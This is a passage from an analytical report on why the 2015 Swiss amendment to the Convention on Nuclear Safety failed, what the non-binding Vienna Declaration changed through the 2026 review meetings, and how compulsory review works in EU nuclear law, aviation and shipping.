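American officials also warned that the amendment would divide the parties. The State Department official told Dahl that the controversy would tie them up "for the foreseeable future instead of working with real problems". The parties did have a more basic problem, which was poor participation. At the 2014 review meeting, seven were absent, others had submitted their reports too late or not at all, and 34 had asked no questions about anyone else's report. *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) reports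 a senior American official's argument that ratification would distract the parties from getting everyone to take part. Some diplomats added that a more punishing treaty might put off countries already reluctant to submit to peer review. This last fear was exaggerated, because a reluctant country could have declined to ratify the amendment and carried on as before.

The Americans preferred to change the convention's guidance. Kang (2015) pointed out in *Diplomatic Conference on the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that the parties could update the guidance immediately, without amending the treaty, and had done so in April 2014 to include lessons from Fukushima. Although this was quicker, the guidance mainly covers how governments should write and review reports. It could require a government to explain why it had not improved an old plant, but a treaty obligation would have given critics a stronger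 reason to demand the improvement.

Kang also reported that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had reviewed the country's plants after Fukushima and ordered safety improvements. Kang expected operators to finish most of the major work by the end of 2016. Critics of the amendment told Reuters that American industry had already spent billions of dollars. The United States could fairly say that it had not ignored the accident, but it was harder to settle whether it had done enough, because French operators were spending far more.

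### What backfitting cost

Électricité de France (EDF), the French state-controlled utility, was spending about €10 billion ($13 billion) on extra safety features for just under 60 reactors. American utilities expected to spend about $3 billion on about 100. Bloomberg took the French figure from ASN and the American one from a utility executive's testimony to the NRC in July 2014.

| | France | United States |
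|---|---|---|
| Expected spending | About $13 billion | About $3 billion |
| Reactors | Just under 60 | About 100 |
| Average per reactor | About $220 million | About $30 million |
| Main measures | Reinforced bunkers for backup power, new emergency cooling, stronger concrete bases under the oldest reactors, special response teams | Portable generators and reserve cooling equipment |

France spent about four times as much as the United States in total and about seven times as much per reactor, though these figures don't measure how much safer the plants became. Spending differed because France wanted a "hardened core" of equipment at each plant that would survive an extreme earthquake or flood and contain the fallout from an accident, while the United States relied more on equipment that staff could move to wherever it was needed. Portable generators are much cheaper and can help in emergencies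 that nobody foresaw, but workers have to connect them, possibly on a site full of debris and radiation.

The economics also differed. Hibbs explains that European governments had for years made owners upgrade their plants continually. Owners could afford this because regulated or monopolistic electricity markets let them recover the cost, while American plants had to compete with cheap natural gas. More than half of the world's reactors were at least 30 years old, and American experts acknowledged that many American ones might close if the CNS demanded major rebuilding. European nuclear companies also feared that their governments would not recognise the differences between old and new designs.

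If the United States had matched French spending per reactor, it would have paid roughly $19 billion more. Durand-Poudret answers the cost objection by noting that Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, had paid almost 4.8 trillion yen in compensation by March 2015, about $40 billion at the time. But this comparison leaves out how likely an accident is. To recover $19 billion in avoided compensation alone, the upgrades would have had to prevent, on average, about half an accident of that size over the remaining life of the American fleet. Counting cleanup costs and lost electricity would make the upgrades easier to justify. The upgrades would also be worth far more at a plant on a dangerous coast than at one on a safe site, which is a good reason to judge each plant separately. The Swiss said their amendment meant this, though its text did not make it clear.

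The American delegation denied that it opposed the amendment because of cost, according to Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. American officials did tell Bloomberg that the nuclear industry would suffer if the amendment passed, because other countries would think the United States took safety less seriously than Europe did. In December 2014 two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Barbara Boxer, wrote to the head of the NRC to protest the agency's part in undermining the proposal.

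Companies that sold reactors had an interest in the amendment's wording. Westinghouse's AP1000 was designed to keep molten fuel inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR and a Russian design, the VVER-1000, used a "core catcher" to hold it outside the vessel. If the parties had later defined what the amendment required of new plants, they might have favoured one solution over the other. Hibbs reports that the companies urged their governments to make sure nobody could single out their designs as falling short and no rule would specially benefit a competitor. He thinks this may have influenced some governments, but there is no direct evidence that it decided any country's position.

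Some governments may also have worried about being sued. The French lawyer Pierre Strohl argued in 1994 that a state that broke its CNS obligations could be liable for the resulting damage under the ordinary law of treaties. A claimant would have to prove that a particular breach caused the harm, which is very difficult when the duties are so general. An explicit duty to prevent long-term contamination would have made this easier to prove. Still, no government had brought such a claim over Chernobyl, so the risk was remote.

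### Russia, Canada, China and India

Russia's opposition was a change of position, since it had proposed its own amendments to the CNS in 2011. It publicly objected to a split between the parties. After the conference, the head of its delegation counted the preserved "integrity" of the convention among the main results, and argued that states would consistently carry out only decisions they had all accepted (Berdennikov, 2015, *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov, head of the Russian delegation*). Russia also had practical reasons for caution. It exported more reactors than any other country, and its newer designs could probably have met the Swiss objective, but it was still running eleven Chernobyl-type reactors at home, which lack the full containment found at most Western plants.

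Canada also signalled its opposition, according to Dahl, who did not report its reasons. In 2011 Canada had criticised the IAEA's Action Plan as timid and wanted more peer review. A country can hold both positions, because foreign reviewers' advice leaves its regulator in charge, while a treaty objective might require expensive changes to its reactors.

Sources differ on how far China and India supported the amendment. In October 2014 diplomats told Bloomberg that both had given the European initiative "some support", because most of their reactors were new or still to be built and safety features are cheaper to include in a new plant than an old one. Four months later, the Swiss regulator named both countries, along with the United States, as major nuclear powers without whose consent a successful vote would have achieved little, but did not say how either would have voted. Their support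 may have faded, or they may have supported the objective but not a treaty obligation. Both had opposed compulsory inspections in 2011, but an objective that their new plants could meet was a much smaller demand.

### The Swiss and French replies

Switzerland answered the argument about the treaty by saying that governments normally amend treaties as circumstances change. Wanner noted that nuclear technology kept developing and that the CNS already contained an amendment procedure. ENSI also said before the conference that no party had questioned the safety principle behind the proposal. If so, the opponents had to explain why they would not accept that principle as law. Their best answer was that they agreed with the aim but could not tell what the text would require them to do at an old plant.

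Singapore, which had no nuclear power plants, made the case for countries that could be harmed by a neighbour's accident. In *Statement by Mr Foo Kok Jwee, Ambassador and Resident Representative of Singapore*, Foo (2015) told the conference that safety concerned all states because accidents "know no boundaries". But he thanked the parties for drafting a declaration and did not press for the amendment.

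France objected most sharply to the outcome. The day after the conference, its nuclear regulator, ASN, complained in *Diplomatic Conference of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2015) that the parties had produced a political statement that added nothing to their legal obligations. ASN warned of "two-tier" safety, because the European Union had made a similar objective binding on its members in July 2014 and the rest of the world had not.

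Opponents of the amendment used almost the same phrase to warn of a different danger, a treaty with one text for states that had ratified the amendment and another for those that had not. Grossi told the conference that such a "two tiered" regime would be "a clear loss". Reviewers would have had to judge some national reports by the new text and others by the old, which would have been awkward but would not have made any reactor less safe. The French were worried about differences between the plants, which already existed and which a declaration could not oblige anyone to remove.

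### Why Switzerland did not force a vote

By February 2015 Switzerland had good reasons to avoid a vote, even if it could have won one. ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* explains that the countries ready to vote yes either had no nuclear plants or already had similar requirements in their own law, as Switzerland, France and most of the European Union did. Most of the yes votes would therefore have come from countries where the amendment changed little. Wanner said that forcing the amendment through "would have been counterproductive under these circumstances".

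The distribution of the world's 438 reactors supports this judgement. The numbers are approximate and refer to the end of 2014.

| Countries | Reactors | Likely effect of winning the vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia and Canada | 150 | None, because they opposed the amendment and could decline to ratify |
| China and India | 45 | Uncertain |
| European Union and Switzerland | 135 | Small, because similar rules already applied |
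| All others | 105 | A new obligation in the countries that ratified |

The amendment would have made the most difference in the last group. Japan and South Korea had about two thirds of that group's reactors, and Japan had already tightened its own rules after Fukushima. Durand-Poudret, writing for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, suggests that a vote without the major nuclear countries would have left most of the world's reactors outside the new rule. That would have been true only if Japan or several smaller nuclear countries had also stayed out.

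A vote would still have had some value, because it would have created a text that other governments could join later, as they eventually did with the 2005 amendment on nuclear material, and made each government state its position publicly. But Switzerland would have had to break the agreement to proceed by consensus, and if it lost, more than a year of diplomacy would have produced nothing. A political declaration was available immediately and had American and Russian support.

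Wanner said governments resisted because many could not have got the amendment ratified at home and many feared the cost of upgrading old plants. An official who had helped organise the October talks had told Bloomberg that the Americans and Russians could probably find enough votes to defeat the amendment, but that their real challenge would be to offer something better. Grossi's working group drafted the alternative, a non-binding declaration of principles to guide the parties.

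In October the organisers had scheduled the conference for five days, from 9 to 13 February 2015, but it took only one. The list of participants does not include Ukraine, where the Chernobyl plant stands. The delegates met behind closed doors at the IAEA's headquarters, elected Grossi president and confirmed that they would proceed by consensus. Grossi told them that consensus on the amendment was impossible and asked them to adopt the declaration instead. Switzerland withdrew its proposal, and the parties adopted the declaration unanimously.

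Japan supported adopting the declaration by consensus, according to *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety was adopted at the Diplomatic Conference* (2015), published by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* treated the outcome as a defeat for the Europeans, while Wanner called it a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety worldwide. Grossi defended it on narrower grounds, telling reporters, "We tried to concentrate on what was achievable now."

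## The Vienna Declaration and its results

The Vienna Declaration keeps most of the substance of the Swiss amendment but has no legal force. It contains three principles, covering new plants, existing plants and national rules, followed by four decisions on how the parties to the CNS would report on them.

### The two texts compared

The table sets the declaration against the amendment, using the IAEA's summary report on the conference, which prints both.

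| Subject | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered by the design objective | All plants "shall be designed and constructed" to meet it | New plants "are to be designed, sited, and constructed" to meet it |
| Releases that cause long-term contamination | Avoid them | Mitigate them |
| Early releases, and releases so large that they require long-term protective measures | No provision | Avoid them |
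| Existing plants | The objectives "shall also be applied" to them | Assessments should find improvements "oriented to meet" the objective |
| Improvements to make | "Appropriate" ones | "Reasonably practicable or achievable" ones, "in a timely manner" |
| Safety assessments | No provision | "Periodically and regularly" throughout a plant's life |
| IAEA safety standards | No provision | National rules "are to take into account" the relevant ones |

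Treaties use "shall" to create a duty, while drafters of political documents often write "are to", which sounds firm but creates no duty. The declaration uses "shall" only once, in the decision to put the principles on the agenda of the 2017 review meeting. The parties also adopted the principles to guide them "as appropriate", so each government can decide when a principle applies to it.

The amendment would have required designers to avoid every release that would contaminate land for a long time. The declaration narrows this to early releases, which can reach people before the authorities have moved or sheltered them, and releases large enough to require long-term measures such as resettlement. Most accidents that contaminate land for decades would also require such measures, so the change probably makes little practical difference. The declaration also covers the choice of site, which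 the amendment left out and which had mattered a great deal at Fukushima.

The parties had argued most about existing plants, and on these the opponents got the limit they wanted, the words "reasonably practicable". Switzerland gave up less than the wording suggests, because the phrase was already in Article 6 of the convention and Swiss officials had described their own amendment in similar terms. Much of the second principle repeats the convention, which already requires "comprehensive and systematic safety assessments" throughout a plant's life, according to a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The declaration is milder than Article 6 because it asks for "timely" rather than urgent improvements and doesn't mention closure.

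The second principle does add two things to the treaty: assessments should recur at regular intervals and should measure an old plant against the objective for new ones. This comparison was the core of the Swiss proposal. A regulator that takes it seriously has to ask how far a 1970s reactor falls short of a modern design, and which of the differences its owner could reasonably remove.

The third principle includes the IAEA safety standards, which the convention's negotiators had refused to include in the 1990s. Its wording resembles Russia's 2011 amendment and, like it, leaves governments free to decide against a standard.

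### Legal status and reporting

The declaration needed no ratification and applied at once to all 77 parties, including the United States and Russia. No party can take another to court for ignoring it. Germany's federal and state governments explain in *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety*, a page on their information portal, that upgrades might become necessary in many countries, but that each country decides for itself whether to make them and how far to go.

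The declaration may still have some legal use. Under the general law of treaties, lawyers interpreting a treaty take account of later agreements between its parties about what it means. A government could cite the declaration when arguing over what Article 6 or Article 18 requires, although the other side could easily respond by pointing to the words "as appropriate".

The declaration takes practical effect only through the convention's peer review. The parties decided that their national reports, starting with those for the 2017 meeting, should cover the principles and describe the improvements each state had made or planned at existing plants. At that meeting, the parties would also review the technical criteria states used to apply the principles, and would choose topics for later meetings based on that discussion. Each state therefore has to explain its measures to the other parties,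 but it decides for itself which measures to take.

### Two verdicts

The Swiss regulator, ENSI, presented the declaration as a practical success. Its director, Hans Wanner, said that the principles differed little from the amendment and were "in part even more specific", citing those on early and large radioactive releases and on regular assessments. He also stressed that every party supported the principles and could apply them without delay. According to the IAEA, Rafael Grossi told reporters that it was "by and large" a good day for nuclear safety.

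The French regulator, ASN, judged the declaration by its legal effect and saw no gain. Both regulators were right about the text, which is more specific than the amendment on the points Wanner named but created no new obligation to improve a plant. The regulators disagreed about whether governments would act on a commitment that nobody could enforce. Bloomberg reported that the American envoy, Eliot Kang, expected the declaration to "reinvigorate the principles of the convention itself". If Kang and Wanner were right, later review meetings should show countries outside Europe changing their rules or their plants because of the declaration.

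### The first reports, in 2017

The parties submitted their first reports on the principles in 2016 and discussed them in Vienna from 27 March to 7 April 2017. The IAEA's *Report of the President of the Review Meeting* (2017) records that a majority of parties said their national requirements already reflected the principles, or that they would address them if they started a nuclear power programme. It gives no number, so the majority could be anywhere from 41 of the 80 parties to nearly all of them. The national reports also varied in detail.

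Most countries with nuclear power programmes had no difficulty with the principles and expected none. A few reported technical problems at their existing reactors and said they lacked guidance on how to apply the principles there. Opponents of the Swiss amendment had made the same complaint, which the declaration did not resolve because it contains no technical criteria.

The parties then disagreed about how much time later meetings should spend on the principles. They argued in the plenary session and in three smaller sessions. The meeting's president, Ramzi Jammal of Canada's nuclear regulator, suggested a working group to settle the matter. The parties eventually agreed that the principles "should continue to be reflected" in their actions and national reports. The president's report does not identify the countries on each side.

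Germany wanted the convention's guidelines to refer to the declaration and to be revised to align with it. The parties agreed to much less. That May, Jammal told a meeting of senior regulators that the guidance on national reports would change "to acknowledge the existence" of the declaration. The United States had preferred changes in guidance over an amendment, but the parties changed little in the guidance.

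Some parties also wanted the next review meeting to examine technical criteria for improving plants, which might have helped the countries that lacked guidance. The parties instead chose ageing management and safety culture as the meeting's special topics. Ageing matters at old plants, but keeping a reactor's pipes and cables in their original condition does not bring the reactor closer to a modern design.

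Since the 2017 review meeting, the IAEA has published each national report 90 days after the review meeting unless the country objects. World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* reports that all the national reports became public for the first time after the 2017 meeting. Switzerland had tried to make publication compulsory in 2012. The 2017 change came from a separate effort by Jammal and the G7 countries to improve the review process, so the declaration deserves little credit for it.

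### Attendance and reporting up to 2026

The parties have held only two review meetings since then. They cancelled the one planned for March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and combined it with the next, in March 2023. This stretched the usual three-year cycle to six years, according to *Nuclear Safety Convention Review Meeting 2023 was successfully concluded* (2023) by SÚJB, the Czech regulator, whose head presided over the meeting. Governments still exchanged reports and written questions for the cancelled meeting, but the country groups never met to discuss them or agree on findings.

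The table combines the president's report from 2017 with the IAEA's summary report for 2023 and the IAEA's for April 2026.

| | 2017 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties to the convention | 80 | 91 | 98 |
| Parties that attended | 77 | 81 | 87 |
| No national report | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Late national report | 21 | 9 | 11 |
| No written questions to other parties | 21 | 30 | 33 |
| Reporting on the principles | A majority reflected them or planned to | Every party operating nuclear plants except one covered them in its report | Reports "confirmed continued alignment", with no count |

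The share of parties that submitted no report rose from 1% to 13% in nine years. The good result in 2017 took unusual effort. Jammal wrote to governments and offered help with their reports. The G7's *2017 NSSG Report* (2017), by the group's nuclear safety experts, linked the number of reports to coordinated diplomatic approaches by G7 members. Many of the countries that joined later have small regulators and no nuclear power plants, so they have little reason to spend staff time on a treaty about those plants.

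None of the 13 countries without a report in 2026 had a nuclear power plant. Failures by countries that run or build plants matter more, and there were several. In 2017, Mexico, which has two reactors, sent a diplomat from its Vienna mission to present its report without enough technical support to answer questions properly. China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, submitted its 2026 report late.

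The 2023 figure is the best evidence that the declaration's reporting provision worked. In 2017 a majority of parties had addressed the principles. By 2023 all but one of the countries with operating plants did so in their national reports, and the exception, which the summary report does not name, explained in its presentation how it met them. Some countries without plants also reported on the principles.

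But these are governments' descriptions of their own compliance. The summary reports do not assess any individual plant against the principles or record any case in which reviewers found that a country had left out an improvement it could reasonably have made. The country groups identified 201 challenges for the parties in 2023 and 164 in 2026. This fall is not evidence of progress, because the parties noted in 2026 that different groups still applied different standards. The summaries also do not show how many of the challenges concerned old reactors.

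The 2023 summary's closest thing to a finding on existing plants is in a paragraph on ageing. Some parties recalled the declaration's second principle, and the meeting encouraged all parties to share their experience of managing old equipment. The 2026 summary gives the declaration one short paragraph. It says the parties "reaffirmed their commitment" to the principles in 2023, but the 2023 summary records only that they had done so in 2017. Governments still support the declaration in principle but no longer seem to spend much time on it.

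### The war in Ukraine

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Ukraine told the 2023 and 2026 meetings that it could only partly meet its obligations under the convention. Ukraine had lost control of the plant. Its regulator could not enter the site, so it could not carry out the regular assessments that the declaration calls for or order improvements there.

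The war in Ukraine exposed a weakness in how the parties report their conclusions, because they adopt the summary report by consensus and Russia is a party. The 2023 summary mentions "the situation in Ukraine due to the armed conflict" without attributing any of it to Russia. In the *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), 41 parties regretted that the summary did not accurately reflect the discussions. All the country groups had discussed the invasion's effects on nuclear safety.

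In 2026 the dispute spread to the national reports, when Russia claimed in its report that the Zaporizhzhia plant had come under its jurisdiction. Euratom and 26 European Union countries condemned the claim and listed ten articles of the convention that Russia was preventing Ukraine from fulfilling, including those on inspection, an independent regulator and emergency plans. The UK government made a similar complaint in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026). Peer review assumes that a state describes plants it lawfully controls and that other states can discuss them in technical terms. It has no procedure for settling who is responsible for a plant, and the 2026 summary leaves the rival statements to a separate report by the president.

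The review continued despite the war. Ukraine submitted a full report in 2026 and sent 276 questions to other parties, about 5% of the total. Governments answered about 96% of all written questions on time in both 2023 and 2026. The IAEA has also kept experts at Zaporizhzhia and Ukraine's other nuclear plants. This outside presence is much closer than any review mission, but it resulted from the war, not from the convention or the declaration.

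### What the declaration changed

The parties had asked the IAEA to consider adding the declaration's technical content to its safety standards. The commission that oversees the standards replied that this content was "already reflected" in the relevant requirements, several of which the IAEA had revised to incorporate the lessons of Fukushima. The declaration was therefore not the reason the standards include these principles.

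The similar objective in European Union law is seven months older than the declaration, so it did not come from the declaration either. According to the German government portal, the Union's members acted together at the conference to get their own objectives into the declaration.

The review meetings provide no clear example of a country outside Europe that changed its law because of the declaration. NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) addresses the principles, as the parties had agreed such reports should, but a report can explain how existing rules meet a principle without any rule having changed. The timing of the first reports also suggests that many governments were describing what they already did. The reports were due in August 2016, only eighteen months after the declaration. Few countries could have written new regulations and rebuilt plants to meet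 them in that time, yet most countries with nuclear programmes reported no difficulty.

Much of the work at existing plants, including the American and French upgrades, had also started before the declaration, and Japan had already tightened its rules. Countries later described these measures in their reports on the principles, but the measures resulted from Fukushima and national regulators' decisions.

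The declaration may have had effects that the meetings did not record. A regulator negotiating with a reluctant plant owner could point out that its government had endorsed the comparison with new designs, and some upgrades may have gone further or survived budget cuts as a result. Showing this would require finding an improvement that a regulator ordered after February 2015, had not previously planned, and justified by the declaration. The summary reports contain no such case. The changes that can confidently be traced to the declaration are the 2017 agenda item, the passages on the principles in national reports and the mention in the guidelines.

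The first principle may matter more in future, because 26 parties were building or considering new plants in 2026. Most current designs already aim to prevent large releases, so a buyer may meet the principle by choosing one. The other parties still need information to check that the site and the construction are equally sound. The declaration did not let other parties require attendance or answers, and Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, did not attend its own country group session in 2023 or answer their written questions in 2026.

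## Compulsory review in the European Union, aviation and shipping

The United States, China and India opposed compulsory nuclear inspections in 2011, yet all three belong to organisations that audit how their members oversee airlines and ships. These are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agencies that write the international rules for air transport and shipping. Both began with voluntary audits and later made them compulsory. The European Union did the same for its members' nuclear regulators.

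| | European Union | Civil aviation | Shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders review | Nuclear regulators, and national reports on a chosen safety topic | National aviation authorities | Governments' work as flag, port and coastal states |
| Legal basis | Directive 2009/71/Euratom, amended by Directive 2014/87/Euratom | A resolution of the ICAO Assembly and a standard agreement with each state | Amendments to the main shipping treaties |
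| Compulsory from | 2011 for regulators, 2017 for topics | 1 January 1999 | 1 January 2016 |
| Main cost of refusing | Court proceedings and possible fines | Limits on airlines' access to foreign markets | More inspections of the country's ships in foreign ports |

In all three fields, the reviewers mainly examine how a government supervises an industry. Their reviews are closer to the IAEA's IRRS missions, which examine regulators, than to its OSART missions, which examine how a plant is run.

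### The European stress tests

Two weeks after the Fukushima tsunami, at a summit on 24 and 25 March 2011, the European Union's leaders asked for safety assessments, which became known as stress tests, of all the Union's nuclear power plants. The plants' operators first assessed how each plant would cope with an earthquake, a flood, or a long loss of power or cooling. National regulators then checked the operators' work. In the spring of 2012, a team of eight foreign reviewers visited each country for several days (Donelli 2012, *Ensreg Forms Task Force To Study Peer Review Proposals*).

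No law required any country to take part, but all 15 EU countries with nuclear power plants did, as did Switzerland and Ukraine. France and Britain did not want the reviewers to examine protection against terrorist attacks, and governments moved that subject into separate talks.

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, reported in October 2012 that no plant needed to close on safety grounds but nearly all needed improvements. It put the cost of these improvements at between €10 billion and €25 billion. Thirty-two reactors, for example, lacked filters on the vents for releasing steam in an accident. The reviewers could not order anyone to install them; that decision stayed with the national regulators.

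### How review became EU law

The EU's first compulsory reviews were not a response to Fukushima. In 2003 the Commission proposed common nuclear safety rules, with checks on national regulators. Britain, Germany, Sweden and Finland were among the governments that blocked it. In May 2007 the member states still insisted that decisions on safety remained "solely with the operators and national authorities". EU Monitor's *Directive 2014/87* (2014) reproduces this statement from a later law.

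The member states accepted a narrower law on 25 June 2009. It required each of them to invite an international peer review of its nuclear regulator and safety laws at least every ten years, and gave them until 22 July 2011 to write this into national law. The preamble, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2009), describes such a review as "neither an inspection nor an audit" and lets each state decide which parts of its system the reviewers will see.

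The EU's procedure made the directive easier to adopt than a change to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS). The directive rests on Articles 31 and 32 of the Euratom Treaty, which let ministers set basic safety standards by a qualified majority, so a few opponents cannot veto them. The EU's Court of Justice had also ruled in December 2002 that the Community shared powers with its members in the fields that the CNS covers, which weakened the argument that the Union had no authority over reactor safety.

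After the stress tests, the Commission proposed a new kind of joint review in 2013. The Commission would choose the topic if governments could not agree on one, and regulators from other countries would carry out a verification mission if a state was slow to act on the findings. The governments removed both provisions. According to the German Federal Environment Ministry's *EU adopts amended directive on nuclear safety*, Germany achieved almost all its main aims in the negotiations, which ended on 28 May 2014. Ministers adopted the amending directive on 8 July, it took effect on 14 August, and member states had until 15 August 2017 to bring their laws into line.

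### What the 2014 directive requires

The directive's safety objective, in Article 8a, applies to a plant's site, design, construction, operation and dismantling. National law must require operators to aim at preventing accidents and, if one happens, at limiting its effects and avoiding two kinds of release:

- early releases that would call for emergency measures outside the site but leave too little time to carry them out
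- large releases after which the authorities could not confine protective measures to a limited area or period.

The objective applies in full only to installations that received their first construction licence after 14 August 2014. Even the French-designed reactors then under construction at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland therefore counted as existing plants. For existing plants, the objective is a reference for making "reasonably practicable safety improvements" in good time. Operators must reassess each plant against it at least every ten years, under their regulator's control.

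The objective is close to the Vienna Declaration's and also contains no numerical limits. In a Q&A on the directive, EUbusiness explains that fixed technical requirements could quickly become obsolete and might discourage operators from doing better. That is a fair reason to avoid a detailed rulebook, but without numerical limits the national regulator still makes the most expensive decision, which is how much an old plant must change.

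Article 8e keeps the ten-yearly reviews of regulators and adds topical peer reviews, held at least every six years from 2017. Each country assesses its own plants on one safety topic, and all the other members may examine the result, with the Commission as an observer. Countries must publish reports on the process and take "appropriate follow-up measures". If an accident requires protective measures outside the site, the country must also invite an international review "without undue delay".

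The first topical review dealt with ageing. Nineteen countries took part, including Switzerland and Ukraine, which EU law does not bind. Their October 2018 report found no major deficiencies in how they managed ageing at power plants, but found that programmes at research reactors were less systematic. It also found that some countries needed to inspect concealed pipes better and pay more attention to ageing at plants whose construction had stalled. The second review, on fire protection, started from national assessments that regulators published in 2023. It covered fuel factories, waste storage sites and plants being dismantled, as well as reactors.

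An outsider can't easily tell whether the results on ageing mean that Europe's power plants managed it well or that regulators were lenient with their colleagues. But the review did produce published criticisms of particular practices and a duty to respond to them, and the CNS has no equivalent duty.

### The court and its penalties

The Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice for failing to write the directive into national law or to apply it. If the state ignores the judgment, the Commission can return to the court and ask for a fine, either a lump sum or payments that continue until the state complies. In 2019 the court ruled against Italy for failing to send the Commission the radioactive waste programme required by a related directive.

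The Italian case concerned a missing document, which is the kind of breach the court is best able to rule on. It could easily establish that a government had not invited a review of its regulator, but it would have much more trouble ruling that a regulator should have ordered a second cooling system at a particular plant, because the directive requires only what is reasonably practicable.

The directive leaves national authorities to write the detailed requirements, license plants, inspect them and decide when one must shut down. It creates no European nuclear safety inspectors. Member states also choose whether to use nuclear power at all, and in 2014 half of the 28 members had no operating nuclear power plant.

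A government that disliked the directive could not withdraw from it and stay in the EU. The directive stopped applying to Britain only because Britain left Euratom along with the EU.

### American checks on foreign aviation authorities

Article 6 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created ICAO, requires an airline to get permission from every country it wants to serve. Article 33 obliges states to recognise one another's certificates for aircraft and crews, but only if the requirements for issuing them are "equal to or above" ICAO's minimum standards. LACAC (2021), a publication of the Latin American Civil Aviation Commission, explains that a state "can and should assure itself" of this before it accepts another's certificates, but for decades governments mostly trusted one another to meet the standards without checking.

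In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then began checking whether foreign authorities applied ICAO's standards. It first visited 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States. The results led it to establish a permanent programme in August 1992, and it began publishing its findings in September 1994, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016).

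The FAA assesses the foreign aviation authority, not the airline. If the authority falls short, the FAA puts the country in Category 2. The country's airlines can normally keep their existing American routes, under closer inspection, but they "will not be allowed to establish new service to the United States", as the FAA put it when it downgraded Costa Rica. A growing airline may therefore lose a lot of business because its government employs too few inspectors.

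India's case suggests that the pressure works. In September 2013 the FAA identified 33 problem areas at the Indian aviation authority, mostly involving staff shortages and training, and in January 2014 it downgraded India to Category 2. India then hired 75 new safety inspectors, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, and regained its Category 1 rating in April 2015. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 until September 2023. The Express Tribune reported that Mexico's airlines could add American routes again once the country regained its rating. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Bangladesh and a group of eastern Caribbean states in Category 2 as of 18 April 2025.

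### How ICAO's audits became compulsory

Other countries resented the American checks, and ICAO offered a less one-sided alternative. Its Assembly had already acknowledged in 1992 that some members might be struggling to oversee their airlines. In 1996 ICAO began assessing states that requested it, using voluntary contributions from other members. Its 67 assessments over two years confirmed that the problem was worldwide. ICAO presented *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*, which recounts this history, at the IAEA's post-Fukushima conference in June 2011, while Amano was proposing compulsory reviews of nuclear plants.

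The heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal in November 1997, after accidents that year had made the subject urgent. Asian airlines had four of the year's six fatal crashes of scheduled flights, and these killed more than 600 people, according to Flight International. The meeting recommended compulsory audits for every country. FlightGlobal reported that both the FAA and the European Commission welcomed the plan, partly because they were tired of being blamed for policing aviation safety worldwide. A Commission regulator said, "Instead of us being the bad guys, Icao will take that role."

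The resistance was mostly about how far the scheme should go. Delegates thought governments would not support ICAO blacklisting its own members, so the agency was given no power to penalise states. They wanted the audits to cover airports and air traffic control, but audits of these areas stayed voluntary at first. The United States and the Commission kept their own checks on foreign airlines or authorities.

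The ICAO Assembly approved the programme by consensus on 2 October 1998, although Learmount had reported in the aviation press during the meeting that states' submissions pointed to only about 90% support. FlightGlobal noted that members also agreed that no one should use the results for commercial gain. A government might otherwise have cited a bad audit to protect its own airline from a competitor.

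ICAO's audits were compulsory only in a qualified sense. In its announcement, ICAO (1998) described them as "mandatory" but also said that they would take place "with the audited State's consent", out of respect for sovereignty. The Chicago Convention does not mention audits, and the Assembly did not amend it. Instead, ICAO's governing Council approved a standard agreement that each state had to sign unchanged. This avoided the years of ratification that the CNS parties would have faced, but it left ICAO with little legal power over a state that refused. A draft resolution in ICAO's *Transition to a Comprehensive Systems Approach for Audits* (2004) still only urged members to accept missions on schedule "as much as practicable".

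A state that turned the auditors away would still have given every other government a reason to doubt its certificates, and the FAA could assess it anyway. States therefore had less to lose by signing the agreement. By 2004 ICAO had completed its first round of audits and follow-up visits.

The programme was also cheap. Warwick, reporting on the Assembly for *Flight International*, put the cost of the first three years at $5 million for 185 states, or about $27,000 each. ICAO kept costs down by examining authorities' records and procedures rather than every aircraft, and by borrowing many of its auditors from member states.

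### What the auditors examine

Before a visit, the state fills in a questionnaire about its aviation system and a checklist comparing its rules with ICAO's. Under the procedure that ICAO (2003) set out for the next phase of the programme, three to five auditors then spend five to ten working days in the country. They look for eight elements of a working oversight system:

1. a basic aviation law
2. detailed operating regulations
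3. an authority with clear functions
4. qualified technical staff
5. guidance and tools for those staff
6. procedures for licensing and certifying people, airlines and aircraft
7. continuing surveillance of those with licences
8. a way of getting safety problems corrected.

The first audits covered only crew licences, airline operations and the airworthiness of aircraft, because crews and aircraft approved in one country may fly over dozens of others. In 2005 ICAO extended the audits to nearly all its safety rules and planned to visit every state at least once in six years. Since 2013 it has instead monitored states continuously and sent auditors where it sees the greatest risk, according to ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. This saves money but can leave long gaps between audits. ICAO audited the United States in 2007 and, according to The Express Tribune, had not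 done so again more than fifteen years later.

### Publishing the results

Assad Kotaite, the president of ICAO's Council, expected publicity to be the main sanction. Under the 1998 rules ICAO could disclose an audit's results after six months if the state had not dealt with the problems. Kotaite disliked harsher penalties and told Warwick that "boycotting a country will not make its airspace safe". He thought most failing states lacked money, information or suitable laws, and that ICAO should combine pressure with help.

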